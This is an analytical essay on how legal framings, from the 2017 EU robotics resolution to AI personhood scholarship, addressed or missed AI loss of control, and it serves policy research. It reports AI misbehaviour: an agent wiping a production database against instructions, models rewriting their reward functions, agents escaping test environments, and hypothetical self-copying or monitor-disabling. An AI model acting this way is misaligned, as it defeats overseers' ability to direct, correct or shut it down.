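# What legal framings of AI, from robot personhood to fundamental rights, made visible and invisible about loss of control

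## What loss of control means and how a law comes to see a risk

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it. Legislators and legal scholars mostly focused on other issues. From the 1980s on, they treated AI as a possible legal person, a substitute for workers, a way of processing personal data, a risky product and a threat to fundamental rights, often as several of these at once. In 2025, a European Union code of practice and a Californian statute, Senate Bill 53, listed loss of control by name. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) left the test environments that their developers had built for them, giving lawyers an actual event to consider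 under both the older and the newer laws.

Each of those headings is a legal framing, meaning a category under which the law addresses AI. The category determines what counts as a harm and who must act. Whether a given framing could include loss of control depends partly on how that term is defined, and the two most influential definitions differ.

### Two definitions

General-purpose AI models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into many systems. Providers of the most capable models can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), whose safety and security chapter defines loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code also lists possible sources of such risks, including misalignment, self-replication, deception, resistance to having goals changed, and models that create or improve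 other models on their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, uses a much stricter definition, which requires that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

The word "reliably" accounts for most of the difference. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to real cases. In one, a coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user clearly could not direct the agent reliably, so the case arguably meets the European definition. It falls far short of the Safety Report's definition, because the agent was easy to stop. The paper used the report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether cases where recovery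 is possible but very expensive would count. The 2026 wording includes those cases, which makes the gap between the definitions slightly narrower, though it is still wide.

It also matters legally whose control is lost, because the answer decides who can be under a duty. If a thief copies a model and runs it, the developer has lost control of that copy, but somebody still directs it, so on a plain reading it is not outside *anyone's* control. The European text refers only to "humans", without specifying which humans.

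Stix and colleagues wanted a scale between the two definitions. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They then sorted outcomes into "deviation" (some harm, easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, hard but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of control (permanent and maximal harm, such as human extinction). They set the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion, adapted from an American assessment of national-level emergencies. The scale has two axes, severity and persistence, but the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both, so the second axis adds little. The scale is still useful because it treats loss of control as a matter of degree. For legal purposes the broader European wording is more practical, because a rule that applied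 only once control was unrecoverable would come too late to require anyone to do anything useful.

Misalignment, which is distinct from loss of control, means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned an unintended goal, but anybody could have switched it off, so it was misaligned and still under control. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment, at least in principle, if somebody instructs a well-behaved system to undermine control or if an ordinary malfunction causes it. The European code accordingly treats misalignment as one possible source of the risk.

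### Sudden and gradual loss

In the sudden kind of loss, a system resists or evades correction, for example by disabling a monitor or copying itself to a server its developers do not run. The Safety Report calls this active loss of control and says it would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the system the access to do so.

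In the gradual kind, which researchers call passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, even though no system resists them. A bank might let a system set credit limits, find that it does well, and stop training staff in the work. If the bank wanted to overrule the system some years later, it would have the legal right to do so, but none of its staff would know how.

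Strictly, these are two distinctions, one about speed and one about what the system does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which borrows its method from accident engineering, treats them separately. Most discussion pairs speed with resistance, although a system could undermine its overseers slowly.

The active kind gets more attention. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. Yet the Safety Report's chapter on the subject deals with the active kind, and the European code's list of sources consists almost entirely of things a model might do. The two kinds also present legislators with different problems. A sudden loss has a date and probably a log file, whereas a gradual one is a series of lawful purchases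 and staffing decisions, none of which looks like an incident.

### What a legal framing does

An example from outside AI shows how much a framing settles in advance. Suppose a valve fails at a chemical plant on a weekday morning. Solvent vapour fills the pump room, two fitters collapse, and some of the liquid runs down a drain into a river. Employment law and environmental law both apply. Details vary by country, but the typical answers to five questions look like this:

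| Question | Employment law | Environmental law |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing is it? | A workplace accident | A release of a pollutant |
| What triggers the law? | Harm or danger to someone at work | A substance escaping beyond what the permit allows |
| Whose injury counts? | The fitters' | The river's, and that of people downstream |
| Who must act? | The employer | The operator who holds the permit |
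| What must someone write down? | The accident, the exposure, the fitters' training | The substance, the quantity, the time and the route |

If the leak had happened on a Sunday, with nobody in the building, the valve would have been just as bad, but much less of the incident would have fallen under employment law. If it had happened on the weekday with the drain blocked, the environmental file might have stayed empty while two people lay in hospital. The last row matters because if no rule requires anyone to record a near miss, regulators can't count near misses later. It is hard to get a risk onto anyone's agenda when nobody can count it.

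Applied to AI, the same five questions ask what kind of thing the law takes AI to be, what fact makes the law apply (an injury, a decision about a person, a sale), whose injury counts, who must act, and what must be documented. The second question is likely to cause the most trouble. Barrett and colleagues report that some of the literature treats losing control of an AI system as a harm in itself, but that the more common view treats it as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. If the more common view is right, a law that applies only after an injury would not yet apply when control is lost, which is when intervention would be most valuable.

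A scholarly literature supports the idea that law shapes what it regulates. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments simplify the world to administer it, and so make some things legible and lose sight of the rest. His best-known case is German scientific forestry. Officials reduced a forest to its timber yield and replanted it in rows of a single species. A generation of trees later, they discovered how much the old forest had depended on what they had left out of their tables.

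Kaminski (2023) makes a related argument about AI law in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Legislators in Europe and America had converged on risk regulation, which means measuring a technology's dangers, reducing them, and accepting what remains for the sake of its benefits. Kaminski holds that this is a choice with "policy baggage". Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use the technology and that the law's job is to fix its problems. It also works best on harms that officials can quantify, and tends to make other harms invisible. One example, taken from the legal scholar Daniel Farber, is the American nuclear regulator's refusal to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. Kaminski was writing about topics such as self-driving cars, hiring software and access to health care, and the people Kaminski feared the law would overlook were mostly members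 of marginalised groups. But the argument also applies to loss of control, which is among the hardest risks to quantify.

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, including the product, the electronic person and the substitute for labour, and traces how such comparisons affect policy from the research stage to the courtroom. One objection Maas notes to the product analogy is that product safety rules fail to address risks arising while a system is still in development. Maas also warns against overstating the influence of framings, which people can resist. In a 2011 experiment, participants who read about crime as a "virus" favoured public-health remedies more than those who read about it as a "beast", but most of them still preferred law and order.

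A law can therefore register a risk to three different degrees. It may name the risk, which an EU text can do in a recital, an introductory clause that gives reasons and guides interpretation but creates no duty. It may oblige someone to act on the risk, which requires an operative provision. And it may apply to an actual event when one happens.

A law can do one of these without the others. The European code names loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition may well not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the July 2026 events. The only part of the definition that plausibly fits is serious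 harm to property, and "property" there seems to mean physical objects. Employment law, by contrast, covers the two fitters whether or not any statute has ever mentioned the solvent.

### How strong the evidence is

A legislator may leave a risk out of a law because the chosen legal category has no place for it, or because the risk seems too remote to address. The second can be a good reason, but judging whether it is requires some sense of how strong the evidence is.

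*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., October 2026) is the most systematic attempt to grade that evidence. It reviews 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that theorists treat as ingredients of sudden loss of control. Three raters judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. A study with even one failing mark was rated "speculative". Mostly middling marks made the property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the result, and mostly good marks made it "highly" plausible or implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities.

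Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible: agency (acting and planning on its own), pursuing a wrongly learned goal, persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the system is scored), self-preservation and strategic deception. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. No property was rated highly plausible or highly implausible.

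The evidence for the six is mixed. Of the seven assessments of strategic deception, four are weakly in favour, two are speculative and one is against, but most of the experiments prompted or strongly nudged the model to deceive. In a study of reward hacking, one team trained models on a series of tasks that were easy to game, and the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions. This happened less than one per cent of the time, but retraining did not eliminate it. The finding on wrongly learned goals rests on a single study, and the reviewers suspected that the behaviour in it might just be erratic.

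There are good reasons not to be reassured by "weakly plausible". The search for studies ended in August 2025 and the models date from mid-2025 at the latest, a long time ago in this field and well before the July 2026 incidents. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. That may never change for the most dangerous properties, because a responsible laboratory would not run a realistic test of whether a model can replicate itself across the internet. Uuk and colleagues add that the theoretical case still holds, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, and that the tendency to do so may appear only in systems more capable than those tested. A sceptic can fairly reply that this last condition makes the theory hard to test.

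The verdict on situational awareness looks especially shaky. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published eight months earlier, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Some of the conflict is about definitions, since the reviewers worried that a model might recognise a public benchmark only because it had memorised it, which would not amount to self-knowledge. That distinction hardly matters for keeping control, because if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, the test no longer shows how it behaves elsewhere. Situational awareness was also the only property whose verdict changed direction when the reviewers tried stricter and laxer scoring, going from highly implausible to weakly plausible.

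The review may overrate the evidence for the risk. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results get more attention than null ones. Under stricter scoring, five of the six weakly plausible properties drop to speculative, and only strategic deception keeps its rating. The raters had also seen AI-generated critiques of the studies, so their scores were not wholly independent. Some researchers doubt this whole line of research. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues have compared work on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much human intention into what the animals did. Hostility among the reviewers is an unlikely explanation for the weak verdict, since the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

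The review also grades each property separately, without modelling how they might combine, and leaves out gradual loss of control.

Expert opinion is no more settled. The Safety Report found in February 2026 that AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, in its demanding sense of the term. It also found that expert views ranged from considering human extinction plausible to believing such outcomes will never arise. The finding of no immediate risk rested partly on agents failing at long tasks. But the report noted that the length of task an agent could manage had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, so that part of the finding will become outdated.

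The studies' dates also matter for judging older laws. All 19 are from 2024 or 2025, so legislators in 2016 or 2017 could not have read them. The argument about loss of control was already old by then, but few experiments supported it. Leaving it out of a law was therefore easier to defend then than it would be now.

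## The European Parliament's robotics resolution of 2017 and the sentence it removed

In May 2016 the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament received a draft that contained an almost explicit warning about loss of control. By January 2017 the committee had removed that warning and added, later in the text, a call for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Most people who remember the resolution remember it for suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". The drafts and amendments show fairly clearly who wanted the warning removed, but much less clearly why.

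Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. The Commission may decline if it gives reasons. The committee used this power for robotics in procedure 2015/2103(INL), titled "Civil Law Rules on Robotics". Its rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and steers it through the votes, was Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. The committee deals mainly with civil, company and intellectual property law, though it also covers the ethics of new technologies. Civil law is largely about what people owe one another, so the obvious question for such a committee was who should pay when a robot did damage.

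### The draft of May 2016

The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), written by Delvaux, opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, then covers robot sales, jobs, hacking and privacy. In Recital I, Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and that, if nobody prepared for this, it "could pose a challenge to humanity's capacity to control its own creation". Humanity might then also lose the ability to decide its own future and "to ensure the survival of the species".

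That is loss of control in about the most severe sense anyone gives the term, but none of the 38 paragraphs of requests after the recitals dealt with it directly. The closest was paragraph 25, in which Delvaux asked the Commission to update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016, but Delvaux mostly meant liability law.

### Five amendments to one sentence

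Members tabled 926 amendments across all the committees involved, according to Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file dated 26 October, contains the first 132 amendments for the Legal Affairs Committee, five of which concern recital I.

Three Liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete the recital (amendment 60). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the statement that AI could surpass human intellect but delete everything about control and survival (amendment 61). In the English version, his cut leaves the sentence unfinished after the words "in a manner".

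The other three amendments kept the warning. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member of the Conservatives and Reformists group, moved the danger to "some future point" and made it depend on whether people monitored AI closely (amendment 62). Notis Marias, from Greece, added that AI might surpass humans only "to some degree" (amendment 63). Delvaux replaced the reference to a few decades with "a long-term perspective" and changed nothing else (amendment 64).

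The committee's final wording, in recital Q of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is only that in the long term "AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". It combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's time horizon and looks like a negotiated compromise. Rapporteurs normally work with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups to replace competing versions with compromise amendments. The committee adopted 64 of these, according to Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics site critical of the project. None of the four members who had proposed a cut is on the attendance list for the final vote, so others presumably argued for it on their behalf.

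The resulting sentence is odd because it keeps the premise of Delvaux's argument and drops the conclusion, so a reader learns that machines may overtake people but not why a legislature should care. Members gave no reasons for any of the five amendments in the file, so readers can only infer their motives from what else they changed.

### What the committee put in

The text gained practical language about control as the warning shrank. Some of it came from opinions that other committees had sent on the draft. The Civil Liberties Committee, voting 47 to 0 with 2 abstentions, considered machines that might learn by themselves or even "self-modify", and wanted a principle that robots must obey humans and remain under human control. The Employment Committee, voting 36 to 7 with 9 abstentions, wanted designers to ensure human control and make robots' operations reversible.

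This is how the main measures related to control changed between the two texts, and who would have had to act on them:

| Measure | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control "at all times" | Absent | Paragraph 3 | Nobody named |
| Research on long-term risks | Only a short-term check on research outcomes | Paragraph 7 | The Commission and national governments |
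| Register of advanced robots | Yes, on criteria the Commission would set | Yes, but only for categories that needed it | Probably makers or owners, if legislation followed |
| Black box recording what the machine did and why | Absent | Paragraph 12 | Probably makers, if legislation followed |
| Off switch | In the licence for designers | Unchanged | Designers who accepted the licence |

These measures were part of a resolution, so none of them was binding. It is fairer to judge them by what would have happened if the Commission had done everything Parliament asked. The committee set out in an annex what the legislation should contain: a definition of smart robots, the register, rules on liability and insurance, access to source code after accidents, and a charter of ethical principles for the Commission to take into account. The annex did not include the demand for control at all times,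 so the Commission could have followed it fully without requiring anyone to keep control.

The demand is also vague. It appears in paragraph 3 of the Parliament's report, alongside a statement that robots should complement human abilities and a concern that children and elderly people might become emotionally attached to them. Members did not define control or say which humans should have it. A manufacturer that can update a robot remotely and an owner who can unplug it both have some control, and lawmakers would have to choose which kind to require, or require both.

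The off switch came closest to being a technical requirement. In the annexed licence, Delvaux told designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", but only if these were "consistent with reasonable design objectives", and a designer could easily have argued that a switch would spoil the product. The accompanying code of conduct was expressly voluntary, but it contained one good idea, that reversibility is "a necessary condition of controllability", meaning that users need to be able to undo what a robot has done as well as stop it. Neither document covers the possibility of a machine working around its own switch.

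The register and the black box would have had more force in legislation, but both dealt with the aftermath of an accident. The committee wanted the register for traceability, in particular so that anyone dealing with a robot could find out which fund or insurance stood behind it. The black box was to record every transaction, including the reasoning behind the machine's decisions. Investigators of a loss of control would certainly want such a record, provided that somebody had a duty to read it before anything went wrong, but the committee proposed no such duty.

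The word "robot" narrowed what the resolution could cover at least as much as the word "person" did, because a smart robot had to have a physical form. Delvaux's draft required "a physical support", which the committee relaxed to "at least a minor physical support". A server arguably meets that requirement, but on the more natural reading, an AI agent that exists only as software, like those that left their test environments in July 2026, would have fallen outside the register and probably outside electronic personality too.

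Two passages came close to describing a gradual loss of control. The Health Committee had asked for training that would let doctors keep "their expertise and authority over robots". The Legal Affairs Committee adopted this request, along with a principle that a human surgeon must always plan an operation and make the final decision to carry it out. It also noted that a driver needs time to react when an automated car hands back control without warning. Both passages are narrow, but unlike paragraph 3, they describe a person losing a specific ability.

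The committee's final report left out the opinion most relevant to whether regulators would notice a problem. In that opinion, the Employment Committee had pointed to research on why AI is hard to regulate: developers may work out of regulators' sight, teams may be spread across several countries, developers may assemble a system from components whose combined effects nobody understands until afterwards, and the system's workings may be opaque. These difficulties plausibly explain how a system could get out of hand before any authority knew of it.

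### The votes and the Commission's reply

The committee adopted its report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament debated it on 15 February and voted the next day, according to the official record of the sitting, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

The sources disagree about the final count. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary of the procedure, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, a news report from the time, gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Both counts exceed the 376 votes needed for a request to the Commission, which required the support of more than half of all 751 members.

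Members took separate roll-call votes on about two dozen passages. Parltrack lists none on recital Q, so the shortened sentence passed without a recorded vote of its own. Members voted separately on part of paragraph 3, and the demand for control at all times stayed in. They fought hardest over the economic passages. They removed the reference to a basic income, and Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

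Before the vote, a Commission representative told a seminar in Parliament that the initiative was timely and raised important questions, in a speech published as Digital Single Market's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017). The Commission later sent a formal reply, SP(2017)310, but did not propose the directive on robotics that Parliament had requested.

### Electronic personality and the question of who pays

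Electronic personality, an often misunderstood part of the resolution, was one of seven options that paragraph 59 asked the Commission to study, along with compulsory insurance, compensation funds and collective claims by consumers. The option in point (f) was to create a legal status in the long run for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

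It addressed a real problem. Suppose a delivery robot that learns its routes by experience knocks down a pedestrian. To claim for negligence, the pedestrian has to find someone who could have foreseen and prevented the accident. To claim under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the pedestrian has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The committee feared that both claims would fail for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, because the harmful behaviour might be neither foreseeable nor a manufacturing defect.

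A company shows how legal personality could help. It owns money and creditors can sue it, even though it is not human and its shareholders usually risk only what they have invested. A robot would similarly have a registration number linked to a fund. The pedestrian would look up the number and claim against the robot, and the fund would pay. Under Delvaux's first draft, owners, makers and customers who paid the robot for its services could all contribute to the fund. The fund would cap claims for damage to property, but not for injuries to people.

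This does not require a robot to be conscious or to have rights in the ordinary sense. In a debate covered in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Delvaux said that there was no question of assimilating robots to humans. The draft had encouraged the comparison by giving electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", but the committee dropped the rights and kept only the obligation to pay.

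The idea is at least a coherent way to compensate victims, though compulsory insurance would do much the same more simply. As a response to loss of control, it has two defects, which it shares with every scheme built on deciding who pays.

Liability requires an injured party. Suppose a company's system copies itself to rented servers, and engineers take three days to shut it down. This is a clear case of losing control, but if the system harmed nobody in that time, there is no claimant and the compensation fund pays nothing. According to paragraph 54 of the report, even strict liability, the version most favourable to victims, requires proof of damage and of a causal link to the robot.

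Insurance and compensation funds also need losses to be of manageable size. An insurer has to estimate how often accidents will happen and how much the worst will cost, and a fund can pay out only what it contains. They can cover a robot that breaks someone's hip, but probably not a system that disables a country's payment network. The harm described in recital I would leave no one to make a claim.

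Defenders of liability can answer that it also helps prevent harm, since a maker who expects to pay for accidents will try to avoid them, and an insurer might refuse to cover a robot without a working off switch. This argument is good for ordinary accidents but weaker for rare disasters, because insurers have no history of claims from which to set a price, and because a firm that a €1 billion judgment would bankrupt has little more to fear from a €50 billion one.

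The committee improved the draft's incentives. Delvaux had proposed that the more autonomous a robot became, the less responsibility other parties should bear. A maker could then have reduced its liability by building a machine that was harder to direct, a particularly bad incentive for a law on this subject. Paragraph 56 of the Parliament's report reverses this, so that greater autonomy and longer training increase the trainer's responsibility. Under the same paragraph, responsibility must for the time being lie with a human and not a robot. The wording is muddled because it also ties liability to how much instruction the robot received, but for anyone worried about control, the change was more valuable than the sentence about control at all times.

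In April 2018 critics including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists attacked electronic personality in an open letter to the Commission. Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* puts the number of expert signatories at 162. The signatories argued that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and had let science fiction distort its view of them. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because a company always has people directing it. Delvaux replied on 13 April that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to look into the consequences. That was a fair description of paragraph 59, but it came too late to change the resolution's reputation.

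The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018 and did not mention electronic personality. It never formally rejected the proposal, which had few remaining supporters, but stopped discussing it.

### Why the warning went

One explanation for the missing sentence, based on the idea of legal framings, is that members were treating robots as possible debtors, and a warning about human survival did not belong in a text about debts. This explanation has some support. The committee stated in its recitals that it was appropriate "to start with civil liability issues", and nearly everything it wanted in the legislation concerned damage that had already happened.

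The record does not support the stronger claim that personhood in particular displaced the control question. The draft of May 2016 contained both the warning and the boldest language on personhood, and the committee weakened both. It postponed electronic personality to "the long run". It also removed the question of whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, and a statement that their legal status was an increasingly urgent question.

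In amendment 100, Delvaux had proposed cutting that last statement. Delvaux's amendment 351 may also have been meant to replace electronic personality with a promise to update the law later, but this is hard to tell from Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, which runs deleted and inserted words together. Still, the politician most closely associated with electronic persons was also one of the three who tried to keep the warning, which is the opposite of what one would expect if personhood had been crowding out control.

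The simpler explanation is that members found the warning speculative, and their other changes mostly fit this. The three Liberals who wanted recital I deleted also wanted to remove the reference to Frankenstein and the claim that humankind stood "on the threshold" of a new era, and to change Delvaux's description of a robot's legal responsibility from "crucial" to "important". The committee cut grand predictions, both optimistic and pessimistic. Along with the threat to the species, it dropped a promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity", which Delvaux, Dzhambazki and Marias had all asked to remove, and a remark about robots becoming self-aware. Marias had also proposed a recital citing Stephen Hawking's objections to AI, but it was not included.

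This explanation is also incomplete, because the resolution kept its references to Frankenstein and to electronic persons, and the latter were hardly less speculative in 2017 than machines that escape control. Concern for industry was probably part of the reason for the cut. Members added assurances about not stifling or hindering innovation to several recitals, and the end of the human species is an awkward subject for a document meant to encourage investment in European robotics. A reference to a mythical monster is less likely to frighten investors. There is no direct evidence that this was anyone's motive, but it would explain why members tolerated some fanciful passages and not this one.

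The members who proposed cutting recital I probably thought its warning was far-fetched or bad for business. The civil liability framing also made the warning easy to give up, since no duty depended on it. If Delvaux had attached even a small duty, such as a requirement to test before sale whether a robot could be stopped, opponents would have had to argue against the test as well as the warning.

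On the evidence of 2016, it was not unreasonable to think the warning speculative. The sensible response to a speculative but very serious risk is to find out more about it, and to its credit the committee asked for that. The draft had contained nothing on long-term risks beyond the warning itself. The committee removed the warning, but in paragraph 7 it called for others to research "the possible long-term risks and opportunities" of AI and robotics, and for a public dialogue on the consequences as soon as possible. This seems inconsistent with the view that members considered only liability.

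After the vote, personhood attracted much more attention than the demand for control. In 2018 critics wrote to the Commission about electronic persons, and Delvaux had to deny a plan to give robots human rights. But the demand for control lasted longer. In 2020 the Legal Affairs Committee was drafting again, this time on the ethics of AI. Paragraph 1 of the draft, in Statewatch's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, would require AI to allow "the retrieval of human control at any time".

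## Legal personhood as a means of restraining AI

Scholars were asking whether a machine could be a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties, more than thirty years before the European Parliament considered electronic personality. Several of them paid more attention than the Parliament did to machines that act against their makers' wishes. Their reasons for considering personhood changed a good deal. In the 1980s they mainly asked what to do with a machine that had committed a crime. In the 2020s a law professor and a philosopher proposed giving machines rights so that a hostile one would have a reason to keep the peace.

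### From machine crime to robot rights

Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, began with the danger of a creature turning on its creator, an old story that he thought had recently become possible. He wanted to know what the law could do about "humanoid" criminality, so he sorted harmful behaviour by AI into four categories, with examples from cybernetics and science fiction, and then reviewed the existing legal principles that might apply.

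The powers he credited to machines were alarming for 1981. In a list that McNally and Inayatullah quote at length in *The Rights of Robots*, he wrote that machines could learn from their mistakes, look for purposes to fulfil, repair themselves indefinitely and reproduce in five different ways, one of which resembled evolution by mutation. Much of this was theoretical, and no machine of the time could do most of it. But the list is still relevant, and self-replication now appears in the European code of practice as a possible source of loss of control.

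Lehman-Wilzig's legal categories were product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, diminished capacity, children and agency. He thought the step from the first to the second was critical. Product liability treats a machine as inert matter, but treating it like a dangerous animal means accepting that it has something like a will, and he believed the law would then inevitably move on to the higher categories. This seems wrong, because courts have accepted for centuries that dogs and tigers have wills of their own, and neither has become a legal person.

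The animal category nevertheless fits loss of control best. Someone who keeps a tiger knows that it may not obey, has to confine it, and is generally liable if it escapes and injures somebody, however careful the keeper was. None of this requires the tiger to have rights or money. Agency fits worst, because an agent acts on another's behalf and "subject to his orders", and a system out of control is no longer subject to anyone's orders.

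Although the article was about machine crime, later writers often cited it when discussing what people owe machines. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reports that one writer cited it in 2007 in a section on what rights AI robots have, and another in 2009 in a discussion of the ethical treatment of conscious robots.

McNally and Inayatullah, two planners who worked for the courts of Hawaii, had already used it this way in 1988, although they still acknowledged some of the danger. They thought robots able to program themselves might commit crimes unconnected with anything a human had programmed. They suggested building in a rule against injuring people and having the robot shut itself down if a conflict arose. They also foresaw that a manufacturer facing a lawsuit would argue that the robot had since reprogrammed itself and should pay its own damages.

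### Solum's trustee

*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) used two imaginary cases to test philosophers' arguments about whether machines could think. In the first, somebody wants to appoint a program as a trustee, to manage property for someone else's benefit. In the second, an AI claims constitutional rights.

The trustee case has three stages. At first the program places investments, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee checks its work and makes the final decisions. Then the program becomes a better investor than people. Trusts whose trustees overrule it generally do worse, so people setting up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice. One trustee can then look after tens of thousands of trusts by signing what the program prepares. Finally, somebody sets up a trust with no human trustee. This saves the trustee's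 fee, and Solum adds that human trustees occasionally steal, or insist on overriding the program and invest badly.

Solum's scenario clearly describes gradual loss of control, though it is written as a story about competence. Every step is a sensible decision by someone with the legal power to make it. Solum asks whether the program could do the job and whether it could pay for its mistakes, and suggests that insurance could cover carelessness. He also argues that if the program runs thousands of trusts without needing a human, a human who might step in during an emergency is not the "real" trustee. He is probably right, but that human would also have had no practice running the trusts.

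Solum comes closer to the control problem with an old example from trust law, in which a trustee is instructed to invest in Imperial Russian government bonds before the revolution. He imagines a program acting as trustee and buying more of the bonds at bargain prices after the revolution. The trust's terms could bring in a human whenever the program determines that it cannot carry them out, but he points out that this works only if the program detects that circumstances have changed. Any safeguard that relies on a system to report its own failure has the same weakness.

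Solum discusses outright disobedience in a footnote. In the main text, he sets aside the need to deter the program from theft because the program he has imagined cannot steal. In the footnote, he concedes that a sufficiently intelligent AI "might commit a crime on its own initiative". An AI trustee, for example, might pick up inside information from other AI systems and trade on it. He also cites a robot, described by the roboticist Hans Moravec, that burgles a neighbour's house to reach a power supply. Both are good examples of a system pursuing an ordinary goal by forbidden means, but the assumptions of his main case exclude them. Elsewhere he suggests that a court might sentence an AI that misbehaved to "reprogramming", which would work only if somebody could still reprogram it.

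In the second case, an AI sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Solum considers the objection that AI systems might be smarter than people and effectively immortal, and "might take over" if they were legal persons. He calls this the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument and finds it difficult to take seriously. He argues that if the danger were real, the solution would be not to create such systems.

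That reply is hasty, because the people who decide about rights rarely decide what to build. The system would already exist when a court heard the claim, and a ruling for the AI would probably end its owner's legal power to alter it or switch it off.

### A person with nothing to lose

The best-known case against robot persons is *Of, for, and by the People*, which Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published in 2017, the year of the Parliament's resolution. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but objected that nobody could meaningfully hold such a person to account and that the humans who made or used it could hide behind it.

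An English case shows how such a shield works. In October 1985 the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to steady the price of tin, ran out of money and left debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. Although humans had run the Council throughout, the creditors could not get a court to make the governments pay.

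Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that recognising AI systems as electronic persons would give firms an incentive to transfer risk to those systems. Company law tolerates a similar transfer of risk because this encourages investment, and it lets courts look behind the company in cases of abuse. He also doubts that punishment would work. A fine would deter an AI system only if the system were programmed to maximise economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself. The authorities can stop a dangerous system without making it a person, by recalling a product or revoking a licence.

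Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, adds that developers who could blame the AI would have less reason to design, test and oversee it responsibly. For anyone worried about control, this is the most serious of these objections, because it concerns what developers do before an accident, whereas most of the argument about liability concerns who pays afterwards.

Some of the practical reasons for robot personhood are also weak. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, conclude that the law can account for contracts made by software without treating the software as a person. Pagallo (2018) thinks that scholars and policymakers often confuse acting as a legal agent with being a legal person. He would consider new forms of legal agency for complicated business dealings, but rejects full personhood for the foreseeable future.

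### The company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued from 2014 onwards that software could get most of the benefits of personhood without any new law. In his scheme, someone forms a limited liability company, a flexible kind of American company whose members can write most of its rules. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to following a particular program's output, transfers the program and some money to the company, and then resigns. The company then has no human members but can still own property, make contracts and sue. The program is not a legal person, but its output determines how the company uses these powers.

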